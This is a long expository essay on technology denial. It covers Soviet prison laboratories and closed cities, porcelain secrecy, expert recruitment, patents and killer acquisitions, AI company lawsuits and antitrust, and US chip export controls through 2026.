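The Soviet Union could control its experts much more tightly. In late 1929 the secret police set up a design office in Moscow's Butyrka prison for aircraft engineers they had arrested, and the prisoners soon produced a fighter, the I-5. The system grew after the mass arrests of 1937 and 1938. Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer, developed the Tu-2 bomber as a prisoner. Another prisoner, Vladimir Petlyakov, led the design of the Pe-2, of which Soviet factories built more than 11,000. After the war, prisoners at Marfino, near Moscow, worked on a secure telephone system for Stalin.

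The prison laboratories held hundreds of specialists at a time, a tiny fraction of the prisoners in the camps. The police had arrested the engineers as supposed saboteurs and spies, and the government then found that it needed their skills. Keeping technology from foreigners was not the main reason for the laboratories, so they are weak evidence about whether confinement prevents leaks, but they are good evidence about its drawbacks.

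The greatest harm was to the people who never reached a prison laboratory. In January 1938 the police shot Ivan Kleymyonov and Georgy Langemak, who had led the Soviet rocket institute. Sergei Korolev, an engineer there, spent months in the Kolyma gold mines and nearly died before officials moved him to Tupolev's prison office. Korolev later led the team that launched the first satellite.

Confinement also led to bad technical decisions, because prisoners could not easily contradict the police officials in charge of them. Leonid Kerber, an engineer imprisoned with Tupolev, recalled that Beria, then head of the secret police, demanded a four-engined, high-altitude dive bomber. Tupolev thought the idea made no sense and had to argue for the smaller aircraft that became the Tu-2. He was famous enough to risk arguing, but a less important prisoner, already accused of sabotage, had good reason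 to follow a bad order, avoid risky designs and hide mistakes.

Prisoners had a powerful motive to finish, since a successful aircraft could win them their freedom. This incentive worked for a fighter or bomber with a clear specification and a date for its first flight, but it is poorly suited to open-ended research, where nobody can define success in advance.

Closed cities were a milder and more lasting form of confinement. From 1946 the Soviet government built secret towns for nuclear work, left them off maps and surrounded them with fences and guards. When Yuli Khariton, the chief designer of the first Soviet bomb, asked for 70 people for one of them, Arzamas-16, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. By the end of the Soviet period, ten nuclear cities housed roughly 700,000 people. In the early years, residents needed special permission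 even to visit relatives. In return they got better food, housing and schools than most Soviet citizens, and many later wanted to keep the fences.

The closed cities seem to have kept secrets well. Western intelligence learned much of what it knew about Soviet nuclear work from aerial photographs, radioactive debris and foreigners who had worked there and gone home. But secrecy also made it harder to catch or learn from errors. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the plutonium works near Chelyabinsk-40 after its cooling system failed. Independent scientists had never been able to examine the plant. Officials moved about 10,000 people from contaminated areas but did not publicly admit the accident until 1989.

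The paperwork of secrecy was also a burden. The economist Mark Harrison studied the Lithuanian files of the KGB, the Soviet security service, and found that roughly a third of them existed to keep track of other secret documents.

### The porcelain secret at Meissen

Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony, used confinement to protect a craft secret. In 1701 he detained Johann Friedrich Böttger, a young alchemist who claimed he could make gold. Böttger and other experts instead learned to make hard white porcelain, which Europeans had until then imported from East Asia. In 1710 Augustus opened a factory in a castle at Meissen, where guards controlled access and managers divided the clay and glaze recipes among different people.

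The monopoly lasted less than ten years. A competitor in Vienna hired Christoph Hunger, who had worked with Böttger but didn't know enough to make porcelain, and then Samuel Stölzel, a Meissen kiln master who did. The Vienna factory was making porcelain by 1719. Stölzel reportedly wrecked moulds and materials there before returning to Meissen the next year, but others had already learned from him. Dividing the secret probably extended Augustus's monopoly by a year or two, because it had made Hunger nearly useless to the Viennese.

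### Recruiting experts instead of confining them

After 1945 the United States brought in more than 1,600 German and Austrian specialists, mostly under a programme called Paperclip. Its aims included using their skills and keeping them from the Soviet Union. Recruitment was therefore also a way to deny technology to a rival, although it worked by making the United States more attractive than the alternatives. Officials concealed or played down the Nazi records of some recruits.

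The Soviet Union took more than 2,000 German specialists east in a single operation in October 1946, most of them without a choice. It put many of the rocket engineers among them on an island in Lake Seliger, apart from the main Soviet programme, and sent most home during the 1950s. The United States gave Wernher von Braun's rocket team secure jobs and later citizenship, and the team went on to develop the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. This contrast suggests that recruitment works better than confinement, although the Soviet Union still launched the first satellite, with its own engineers in charge.

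Secret technology leaked through experts who were sent home. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviets captured in 1945, helped develop a simple and efficient gas centrifuge in the Soviet Union. Before releasing captured experts, the Soviets kept them away from secret work for a time so that their knowledge would go out of date. Zippe left in 1956, and between 1958 and 1960 he rebuilt the centrifuge from memory at the University of Virginia. European engineers developed his design further, and the designs that Khan took to Pakistan came partly from their work.

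The United States made a similar mistake with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 officials accused him of being a communist and took away his security clearance. When he tried to leave, they kept him in the country for five years, partly hoping his knowledge would become obsolete. They let him go in 1955, during talks over American prisoners in China. By then their treatment of him had left him with no wish to stay, and his knowledge, though five years out of date, was still decades ahead of China's. He went on to lead China's missile programme.

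When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad, so they paid them to stay. An international centre that opened in Moscow in 1994 funded civilian research by tens of thousands of former weapons specialists. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* raises the question of where countries such as Iran found their nuclear workforce if they weren't hiring these people. One likely answer is that they trained their own specialists, which neither payments nor travel bans in Russia could have prevented.

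### Travel limits on AI researchers

China already limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and heads of state-owned companies. In 2026 it extended these limits to private AI companies. Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before going abroad, according to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*).

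New national rules that took effect on 15 September allow China to stop people from leaving the country if they endanger its "industrial or technological security". In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian said the outside world would learn how China used this "wide remit" only from actual cases. The Thai site RYT9 cited a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo that the rules were aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies.

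Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. Another Newtalk report noted that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone on the list. A rule that covers relatives makes defection much harder, because a researcher who leaves alone may not see his family again for years.

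One reason for the tighter limits was Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company. Officials worried about losing both technology and talent, and eventually made Meta undo the deal. According to Bloomberg's report, as summarized by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, ambitious researchers may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. Those who expect to become important have a reason to go before the authorities notice them, so the limits may keep today's experts while driving away some of the next generation.

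American limits, such as the deemed export rule, mostly restrict what foreigners can access. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that in June 2026 the government required a licence before foreigners, even those living in the United States, could use Anthropic's most advanced models. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. By September 2020 officials had cancelled more than 1,000 visas.

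Such limits are costly for a country that depends on foreign talent. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 and selected roughly the top fifth:

| Share of top AI researchers, 2022 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree there | 47% | 18% |
| Worked there | 28% | 42% |
| Share of those at American institutions, by country of first degree | 38% | 37% |

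The United States employed slightly more top researchers who had begun their studies in China than in America. Excluding them would damage American research and might send home the people China wants, as happened with Qian. Most have stayed so far. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were in 2025.

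China also depends less on returning researchers than it once did. The share of researchers in MacroPolo's count who worked in China rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022. In 2025 researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 authors of DeepSeek's papers. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution. More than half had studied and worked only in China, so American limits on foreign staff could not have kept them from learning to build advanced models.

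China's travel limits don't stop AI researchers from sharing much of their knowledge through papers, published code and published models. An exit ban can protect only unpublished knowledge, such as how to keep a very large training run stable or which experiments failed. This knowledge is valuable, but companies in other countries have thousands of their own researchers working on the same problems. Researchers in California can also take what they learn to a new employer, because courts there refuse to enforce most non-compete clauses. A Chinese ban can therefore slow the spread of methods that only Chinese teams know, but it has little effect on methods that researchers in several countries are likely to discover independently.

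## Patents, trade secrets and standards as means of exclusion

Firms keep technology from competitors mainly through legal rights, since they cannot close borders or lock up their engineers. Patents, trade secrets and control over technical standards have each protected monopolies for years. But firms need courts to enforce most of these rights, and governments have sometimes taken them away.

### How each right excludes competitors, and when it ends

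An inventor who takes out a patent has to publish how the invention works. In return, the inventor can sue anyone else who makes, uses or sells it, even someone who invented it independently. In most countries this right lasts 20 years from the application. It applies only where a government has granted it. Competitors can also read the published description and look for another way to do the same thing.

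A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide. The law punishes theft and breach of confidence, but competitors may use the secret if they discover it themselves or work it out from a product on sale. Trade secrets have no fixed term. One with a 3 percent chance of getting out each year lasts 33 years on average, longer than a patent, while one with a 20 percent chance lasts five years.

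A technical standard is a shared way of making products work together, such as a plug shape or a programming interface. A firm can exclude competitors by owning patents that every compatible product must use, or by refusing to share the interface. Standards bodies usually make members promise to license such patents on reasonable terms, but a firm whose own product has become the standard has often made no such promise. Its control lasts until customers find it worthwhile to switch or a regulator intervenes.

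AI companies rely more on secrecy than on patents, because a training method may be out of date within a few years and outsiders can't see which methods a company uses inside its data centers. In 2019 Google obtained an American patent on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, but its competitors still built their models on the transformer.

### Watt's steam engine

James Watt patented his main improvement to the steam engine in 1769. Older engines cooled their cylinder with water at every stroke and then had to reheat it, whereas Watt's condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot and the engine burned far less coal. In 1775 Parliament extended his patent to 1800. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged mines a third of the value of the coal they saved.

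The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argued in a 2008 book that James Watt's steam engine patent held back steam power. By their figures, Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under the patent and more than 4,000 a year over the next thirty years. Fuel efficiency hardly changed under the patent but rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. Boulton and Watt sued other engine builders and opposed Jonathan Hornblower's request that Parliament extend the patent on his two-cylinder engine. Patents also hindered Watt, who used a more complicated set of gears because James Pickard had patented the use of a crank to turn a wheel.

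George Selgin and John Turner dispute this account. The biggest later gains came from high-pressure steam, and a high-pressure engine needs no condenser because it can release its steam into the air. They argue that Watt's patent gave inventors a reason to develop such engines, which could not be built until boilers were stronger. However, the patent also described an engine that released its steam into the air, so anyone who built one risked a lawsuit.

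The timing weakens the case against Watt, because the large gains in efficiency began about ten years after his patent expired. They came mostly from Cornwall, where mine engineers began publishing the performance of their engines in 1811 and copied each other's improvements. The patent probably delayed some improvements to condensing engines, especially in the 1790s, but it can't explain the whole gap.

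### The Bell System

Alexander Graham Bell's main telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies then entered the American market, and by 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones. By then the Bell company was excluding many of them in another way, by refusing to connect them to its long-distance lines. A network of 1,000 people allows about 500,000 pairs to talk, while one of 10,000 allows about 50 million, so a small company that couldn't connect to the Bell network had much less to offer.

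Under government pressure, Bell agreed in 1913 to connect independent telephone companies to its network, but it remained dominant. It later forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment. Federal regulators upheld this rule even for the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep calls private, but a court overruled them in 1956.

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Bell from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. The Defense Department objected because Western Electric made missiles and ran a nuclear weapons laboratory. The 1956 consent decree that settled the case let Bell keep Western Electric but required it to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents free of charge and to stay out of most other businesses.

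In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other companies. The decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, which Watzinger and colleagues put at 17 percent in their 2017 working paper. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

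But innovation rose only outside telecommunications. A newcomer could now use Bell's patents to make telephone equipment, but Bell was the main customer and bought from Western Electric. Bell's control of the network excluded competitors even without the patents. Outside telecommunications, some of the gain may have come from the ban on Bell entering other businesses, which removed a powerful potential competitor. Equipment makers gained substantial access to the market only in 1968, when regulators let customers attach other companies' devices, and in 1984, when the government broke up Bell.

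### Buying a competitor's project to end it

A dominant firm can also buy a technology before it becomes a threat. A monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer would, because the product replaces some of the monopolist's own sales. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, show that this weaker incentive, which resembles the political replacement effect, can lead a firm to buy a project in order to shut it down.

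Suppose a drug company earns 100 from its drug. A start-up could spend 30 to finish a competing drug that would earn 60 and cut the older company's earnings to 50. The start-up would go ahead, for a profit of 30. If the older company owned both drugs, it would earn 120, only 20 more than before, so it wouldn't spend 30 to finish the second one. But it would lose 50 if the start-up succeeded. It can therefore offer 40 for the project and close it. Both companies would be better off, but patients wouldn't get the new drug.

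In the early 2000s the American company Questcor had a monopoly through its drug Acthar, which treats infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, but did not develop the drug. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American antitrust agency, sued, and in 2017 Questcor's parent company agreed to pay $100 million and license Synacthen to another firm.

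To find out how common this is, Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects from more than 4,000 companies over about 25 years, tracking projects before and after a sale. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the acquired drug had the same therapeutic class and biological mechanism as one of the buyer's.

After a purchase, drug projects that overlapped with one of the buyer's own drugs were 23.4 percent less likely to continue than projects that did not. Before the purchase, the two groups had progressed at the same rate. The difference was concentrated where the market had little competition and the patent on the buyer's drug had a long time left to run, as the theory predicts. Purchases of overlapping projects also clustered just below the price at which companies must notify the FTC.

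Cunningham and colleagues tested several innocent explanations:

- Buyers might keep only the best of several projects, but the pattern also held for companies with a single drug.
- Buyers might want the staff or the technology, but only 22 percent of the inventors went on to work for the buyer, and there was no sign that buyers reused the technology.
- The projects might already have been failing, but development had not slowed before the sale.

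"Killer Acquisitions" estimates that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in its sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. To illustrate the calculation with round numbers, if 20 percent of non-overlapping projects continue but only 15 percent of overlapping ones do, buyers may have killed a quarter of the overlapping projects. If a quarter of all purchases overlap, killer acquisitions would make up about 6 percent of the total.

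The estimate relies on motives inferred from outcomes. *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a review by the consultancy Economists Incorporated, calls the evidence strong but not definitive. It notes that only about a fifth of acquired projects continue, regardless of who buys them, so many of the closed projects might never have reached patients. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ending killer acquisitions would raise the industry's rate of drug development by a little over 4 percent. They are unsure whether society would gain overall, because the hope of selling to a large company encourages people to start drug projects.

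Acquisitions also end some projects by accident. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) found that takeovers drive inventors away, and suggests that most of the damage is unintended. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, where it is much harder to tell whether two projects overlap. Economists also disagree about what counts as a "killer acquisition". *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) notes that some use the term only for purchases that end a product, while others include any purchase that removes a competitor.

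### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause forbids an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving, often a year. It protects tacit knowledge better than trade secret law does, because the former employer doesn't have to prove that anyone took anything.

In 1985 Michigan's legislature repealed an old law and, apparently by accident, made non-competes enforceable. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used this as a natural experiment, comparing Michigan's inventors with those in other states that did not enforce such clauses. They found that the change reduced moves between employers by about 8 percent. The effect was larger for specialists, whose skills are useful to fewer employers. So non-competes slow the movement of knowledge, but most inventors who would have moved still do.

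The FTC tried to ban most non-competes nationally in 2024. A Texas court struck down the ban before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025, leaving the matter to the states. AI companies in California still can't rely on non-competes. Britain allows them, and in 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was paying some departing British staff not to work for competitors for up to a year, long enough for much of what they know to go out of date.

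A company can also keep workers from a competitor by buying the company they work for. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models two competing firms and a start-up in an unrelated market. In the model, one firm may buy the start-up just to keep its staff away from the other, even if they would do better work at the start-up. But the staff can still resign after the acquisition.

### AI companies' contracts and lawsuits

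OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's terms of service restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones. The terms cover distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. A company can enforce them without going to court by closing a customer's account. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models for breaking its terms, WIRED reported. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry.

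Such terms bind only people who accept them. A developer who collects chatbot answers that others have posted online has not accepted them, and an American company may struggle to enforce a judgment in China. The terms are more useful against large domestic companies, which have assets and a reputation to lose.

Customers can become dependent on a model even when alternatives aren't banned. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research that closed models get about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, although open models are often cheaper and increasingly close in performance. It attributes this partly to developers writing their software around one company's interface. When OpenAI changed access to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly changes.

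Trade secret suits have been less effective so far. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that departing engineers had taken source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI pointed only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI tried again, but in June Lin ruled that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). This time she barred xAI from amending its complaint.

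Apple makes more specific allegations in its own suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026 over plans for consumer devices. It says a former employee kept a company laptop and exploited a login flaw to download dozens of confidential hardware files, according to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026). It later accused at least 11 more former employees, as Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* recounts. OpenAI countersued on 27 November, saying that 400 people have left Apple to join it and accusing Apple of using the courts to scare others out of leaving and of stealing secrets itself. Apple denies this and says OpenAI is under an order to stop using its confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). If Apple wins, it can recover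 files and damages, but its former employees will still know how to design a phone.

### Cloud deals, Nvidia and the antitrust authorities

Exclusive supply deals can deny competitors compute or customers, but they are hard to maintain when demand grows quickly. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. OpenAI later wanted more compute than Microsoft was ready to supply, and in January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right to match other providers' offers instead of exclusivity. It gave up that right in October 2025.

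Nvidia's position is stronger because its CUDA software has become a standard. Developers have written much of their AI code for CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia's chips. Suppose another company's chips would save a customer 20 percent, but rewriting the customer's software would cost $5 million. A customer that spends $10 million a year on chips would need two and a half years to recover the cost. One that spends $1 billion would recover even a $50 million rewrite in three months. CUDA therefore deters small customers from switching much more than large ones. Google designs its own AI chips, and Nvidia's competitor AMD has won orders worth billions of dollars from AI companies and cloud providers.

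The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's conduct since the Biden administration. According to 鲍's summary of October 2026 Reuters reporting, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, officials are asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from the start-up Groq. If it did, Nvidia would be using a shortage of chips to exclude competitors from the markets for those other products. The department has not accused Nvidia of breaking the law.

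Officials are also looking at two of Nvidia's deals:

- **Groq.** Nvidia licensed the start-up's chip technology and hired its top executives instead of buying the company. The department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Press accounts put the price at $17 billion or $20 billion.
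- **Hugging Face.** Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.9 billion for this site, where developers share open AI models. Officials want to know whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", as Stan (2026) reported in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

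European authorities may have trouble reviewing the Hugging Face purchase. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) explains that EU merger rules normally require at least two of the companies to have more than €250 million each in EU sales, while Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is only about $150 million. An EU court is due to rule in December 2026 on whether regulators could review Nvidia's earlier purchase of the start-up Run:ai, which also fell below the threshold. If Nvidia wins, dominant companies will find it easier to buy young competitors in Europe. France's separate investigation of Nvidia was almost complete in July, according to *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026).

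### When the state helps the firm

A firm can refuse a sale or close an account by itself, but it needs a court to stop someone who already has its technology from using it. It also needs the government to respect its rights. Germany's chemical companies had led the world, but they could not stop the United States from seizing their patents after it entered the First World War and licensing them to American firms. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that American patenting rose by about 20 percent in the affected fields.

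A firm can exclude far more competitors when the government wants it to dominate. In 1919 the US Navy did not want British-owned Marconi to control long-distance radio, so it urged General Electric not to sell Marconi its best transmitters. General Electric instead set up the Radio Corporation of America, which took over Marconi's American business and pooled the main American radio patents. This kept out a foreign challenger and gave a few American companies control over their domestic competitors. The arrangement lasted until 1932, when a lawsuit the Justice Department had filed in 1930 forced the owners to separate.

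Governments have similar reasons to support AI companies today. Stan reported that the Justice Department declined to comment on its Nvidia investigation but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence". It could drop the investigation if it decided that a dominant Nvidia helped the United States compete with China. The government can also treat a leak as a crime against the state. OpenAI faced only a lawsuit, which it won, after hiring the engineers from xAI. But in January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking AI secrets to benefit China, and he faced years in prison.

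A firm backed by the state no longer has to fear antitrust cases like those that opened up Bell's patents and broke up the radio monopoly, and its domestic competitors have nobody to appeal to. Foreign competitors can still ignore its patents if their own governments let them, so keeping the technology from them requires control over something they have to import.

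## Controlling chips and the factories that make them

China's AI companies depend heavily on foreign chips, and its chip factories depend on foreign machines. The United States has restricted exports of both since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The controls have probably left China with much less compute than it would otherwise have, but smuggling, renting and reversals of American policy have weakened them.

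### From design software to data center

Nvidia's B200 chip has 208 billion transistors. Engineers design such chips with software that lays out the circuits and predicts how they will behave. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, have about three-quarters of the world market for this software. A new competitor would need confidential data from the leading chip factories. In May 2025 the US government blocked sales of the software to China, then allowed them again in July as part of a deal in which China eased its restrictions on rare earth metals.

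A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's design onto a silicon wafer. The smallest detail it can print in one pass is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the machine can focus, and k depends on the factory's methods and is about 0.3 in practice. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them.

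- With EUV light, λ is 13.5 nanometres and NA is 0.33, so the smallest detail is about 12 nanometres.
- With the older deep ultraviolet light, λ is 193 nanometres and NA is 1.35, so the smallest detail is about 43 nanometres.

A factory with only the older machines can print finer patterns by making several passes over each layer, but every pass adds cost and another chance of error. If a chip has 20 critical layers and each pass succeeds on 99 percent of chips, one pass per layer leaves 82 percent of the chips working, while four passes per layer leave 45 percent.

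An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. It has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses, because air and glass absorb the light. ASML spent about two decades developing the machines and relies on thousands of suppliers. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from selling them to China since 2019.

TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the market for making other companies' chips in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC had 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures include simple chips, and TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is higher. Making an advanced chip takes months and more than a thousand steps,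 and engineers learn the right settings largely from failed batches. Samsung and Intel also have EUV machines, but both have trailed TSMC for years.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. A computer running a model with 200 gigabytes of weights has to read all of them for every token it generates. If the memory delivers 10 terabytes a second, the computer can generate at most 50 tokens a second for one user. With memory a tenth as fast, the limit is five, however fast the processor is.

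Three companies make nearly all of this memory. SK hynix had about 50 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to rounded figures in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Memory makers have to grind each chip thinner than a hair and join the layers with thousands of vertical connections, and one bad layer can ruin the stack.

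In the last manufacturing step, called packaging, a factory mounts the processor and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC does most of this work as well. Supplies of both packaging and memory have lagged behind demand, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), so a country that could make good processors but lacked these would still be short of finished chips. China depends least on others for running data centers, since it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

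### Denying chips and denying machines

A ban on chip sales works quickly because chips become obsolete quickly. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best data center chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a new chip is about eleven times as fast as a five-year-old one. But the ban has to hold continuously, because a challenger can close much of the gap with one large purchase.

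A ban on chipmaking machines takes longer to have an effect than a ban on chips, but the effect lasts longer. Lithography machines can work for decades. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers a month, each wafer has room for 60 large processors, and 40 percent of them work. The factory would make almost 2.9 million working processors a year, many times more than smugglers are likely to bring in. Existing machines also need spare parts and servicing, so a government can still put pressure on a factory after its machines have arrived.

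### The precedent of CoCom

CoCom, which restricted Western exports to the Soviet bloc, rested on an informal agreement and had no power to punish anyone. Its members kept lists of arms, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses. A government that wanted to sell a listed item usually needed the consent of all the others. Each government enforced the rules through its own laws.

Computers are the strongest evidence that CoCom worked. IBM delivered its first System/360 computers in 1965. The Soviet Union and its allies decided to copy the design and began producing their versions around 1972. Copying kept them years behind, which meant a large gap in performance because computers were improving so fast. If chips double in performance every two years, the leader's chips are almost six times as fast as those of a country five years behind.

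The Soviets obtained a lot of restricted equipment despite the export controls. In 1982 the CIA estimated that the chipmaking machinery they had acquired from the West could meet all their military's needs for high-quality microelectronics. They still lagged, largely because their factories lacked skilled workers, pure materials and demanding commercial customers. The controls therefore explain only part of the American lead. A panel of the US National Academies estimated that the controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985.

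China is a harder target than the Soviet Union was because it has a huge electronics industry, private companies that compete with each other and a large market for the chips it makes. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is little use against China because it works by consensus and Russia is a member. The United States relies instead on a rule that gives it authority over chips made abroad with American software or machines, which nearly every advanced chip factory uses. In 2023 it also persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their own sales of chipmaking machines.

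### American policy from 2022 to 2026

The American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H20 can do 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, and the B300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025, about 56,000.

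| Date | American policy | Nvidia's best chip for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts powerful chips with fast connections, and chipmaking machines | H800 |
| October 2023 | Restricts powerful chips whatever their connections | H20 |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Older or weaker chips |
| July 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 | H20 |
| January 2026 | Considers licences for the H200 case by case | H200 |

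The 2022 rule applied only to chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips and sold these versions to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained on a few thousand H800s and wrote software to compensate for the slow connections.

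The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule dropped the connection test. It also added a test of performance density, or TPP divided by the chip's area, so that companies couldn't get around the limit by using many small, efficient chips. In December 2024 the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

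In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies, and controlled the weights of some of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not replace it for another 18 months. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers that Chinese AI companies used, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

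In April 2025, the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, which left the company with billions of dollars of unsold stock. In July, the government agreed to allow the sales again. In December, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200 if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this cut the gap between the best chip in America and the best that Nvidia could sell to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, the same gap as under the 2022 rule.

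Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. It then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why or for how long (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, the controls mostly followed where a chip went and who owned it. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy at home. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which officials released on 16 November and which took effect three days later, makes several changes:

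- Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The company's headquarters, or its parent company's, determines whether the rule applies.
- Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. American companies' data centers are exempt if the seller reports the shipments.
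- Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip doesn't need a licence if its designer is from a restricted country.
- The diffusion rule is formally gone.

The last of the new restrictions responds to TSMC's failure to check a Chinese customer. TSMC had made processors for the customer, and they ended up in AI chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that Huawei obtained more than two million of these processors. If that is right, China may have gotten more processors through this one failure than through years of smuggling.

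A "large amount" of compute means more than 12 million TPP in one data center or a group of linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s or 215 B300s. If each H200 did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 760 of them would take about seven and a half months to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. The rule therefore still lets Chinese companies rent enough compute for useful work, but not enough to train the largest models quickly.

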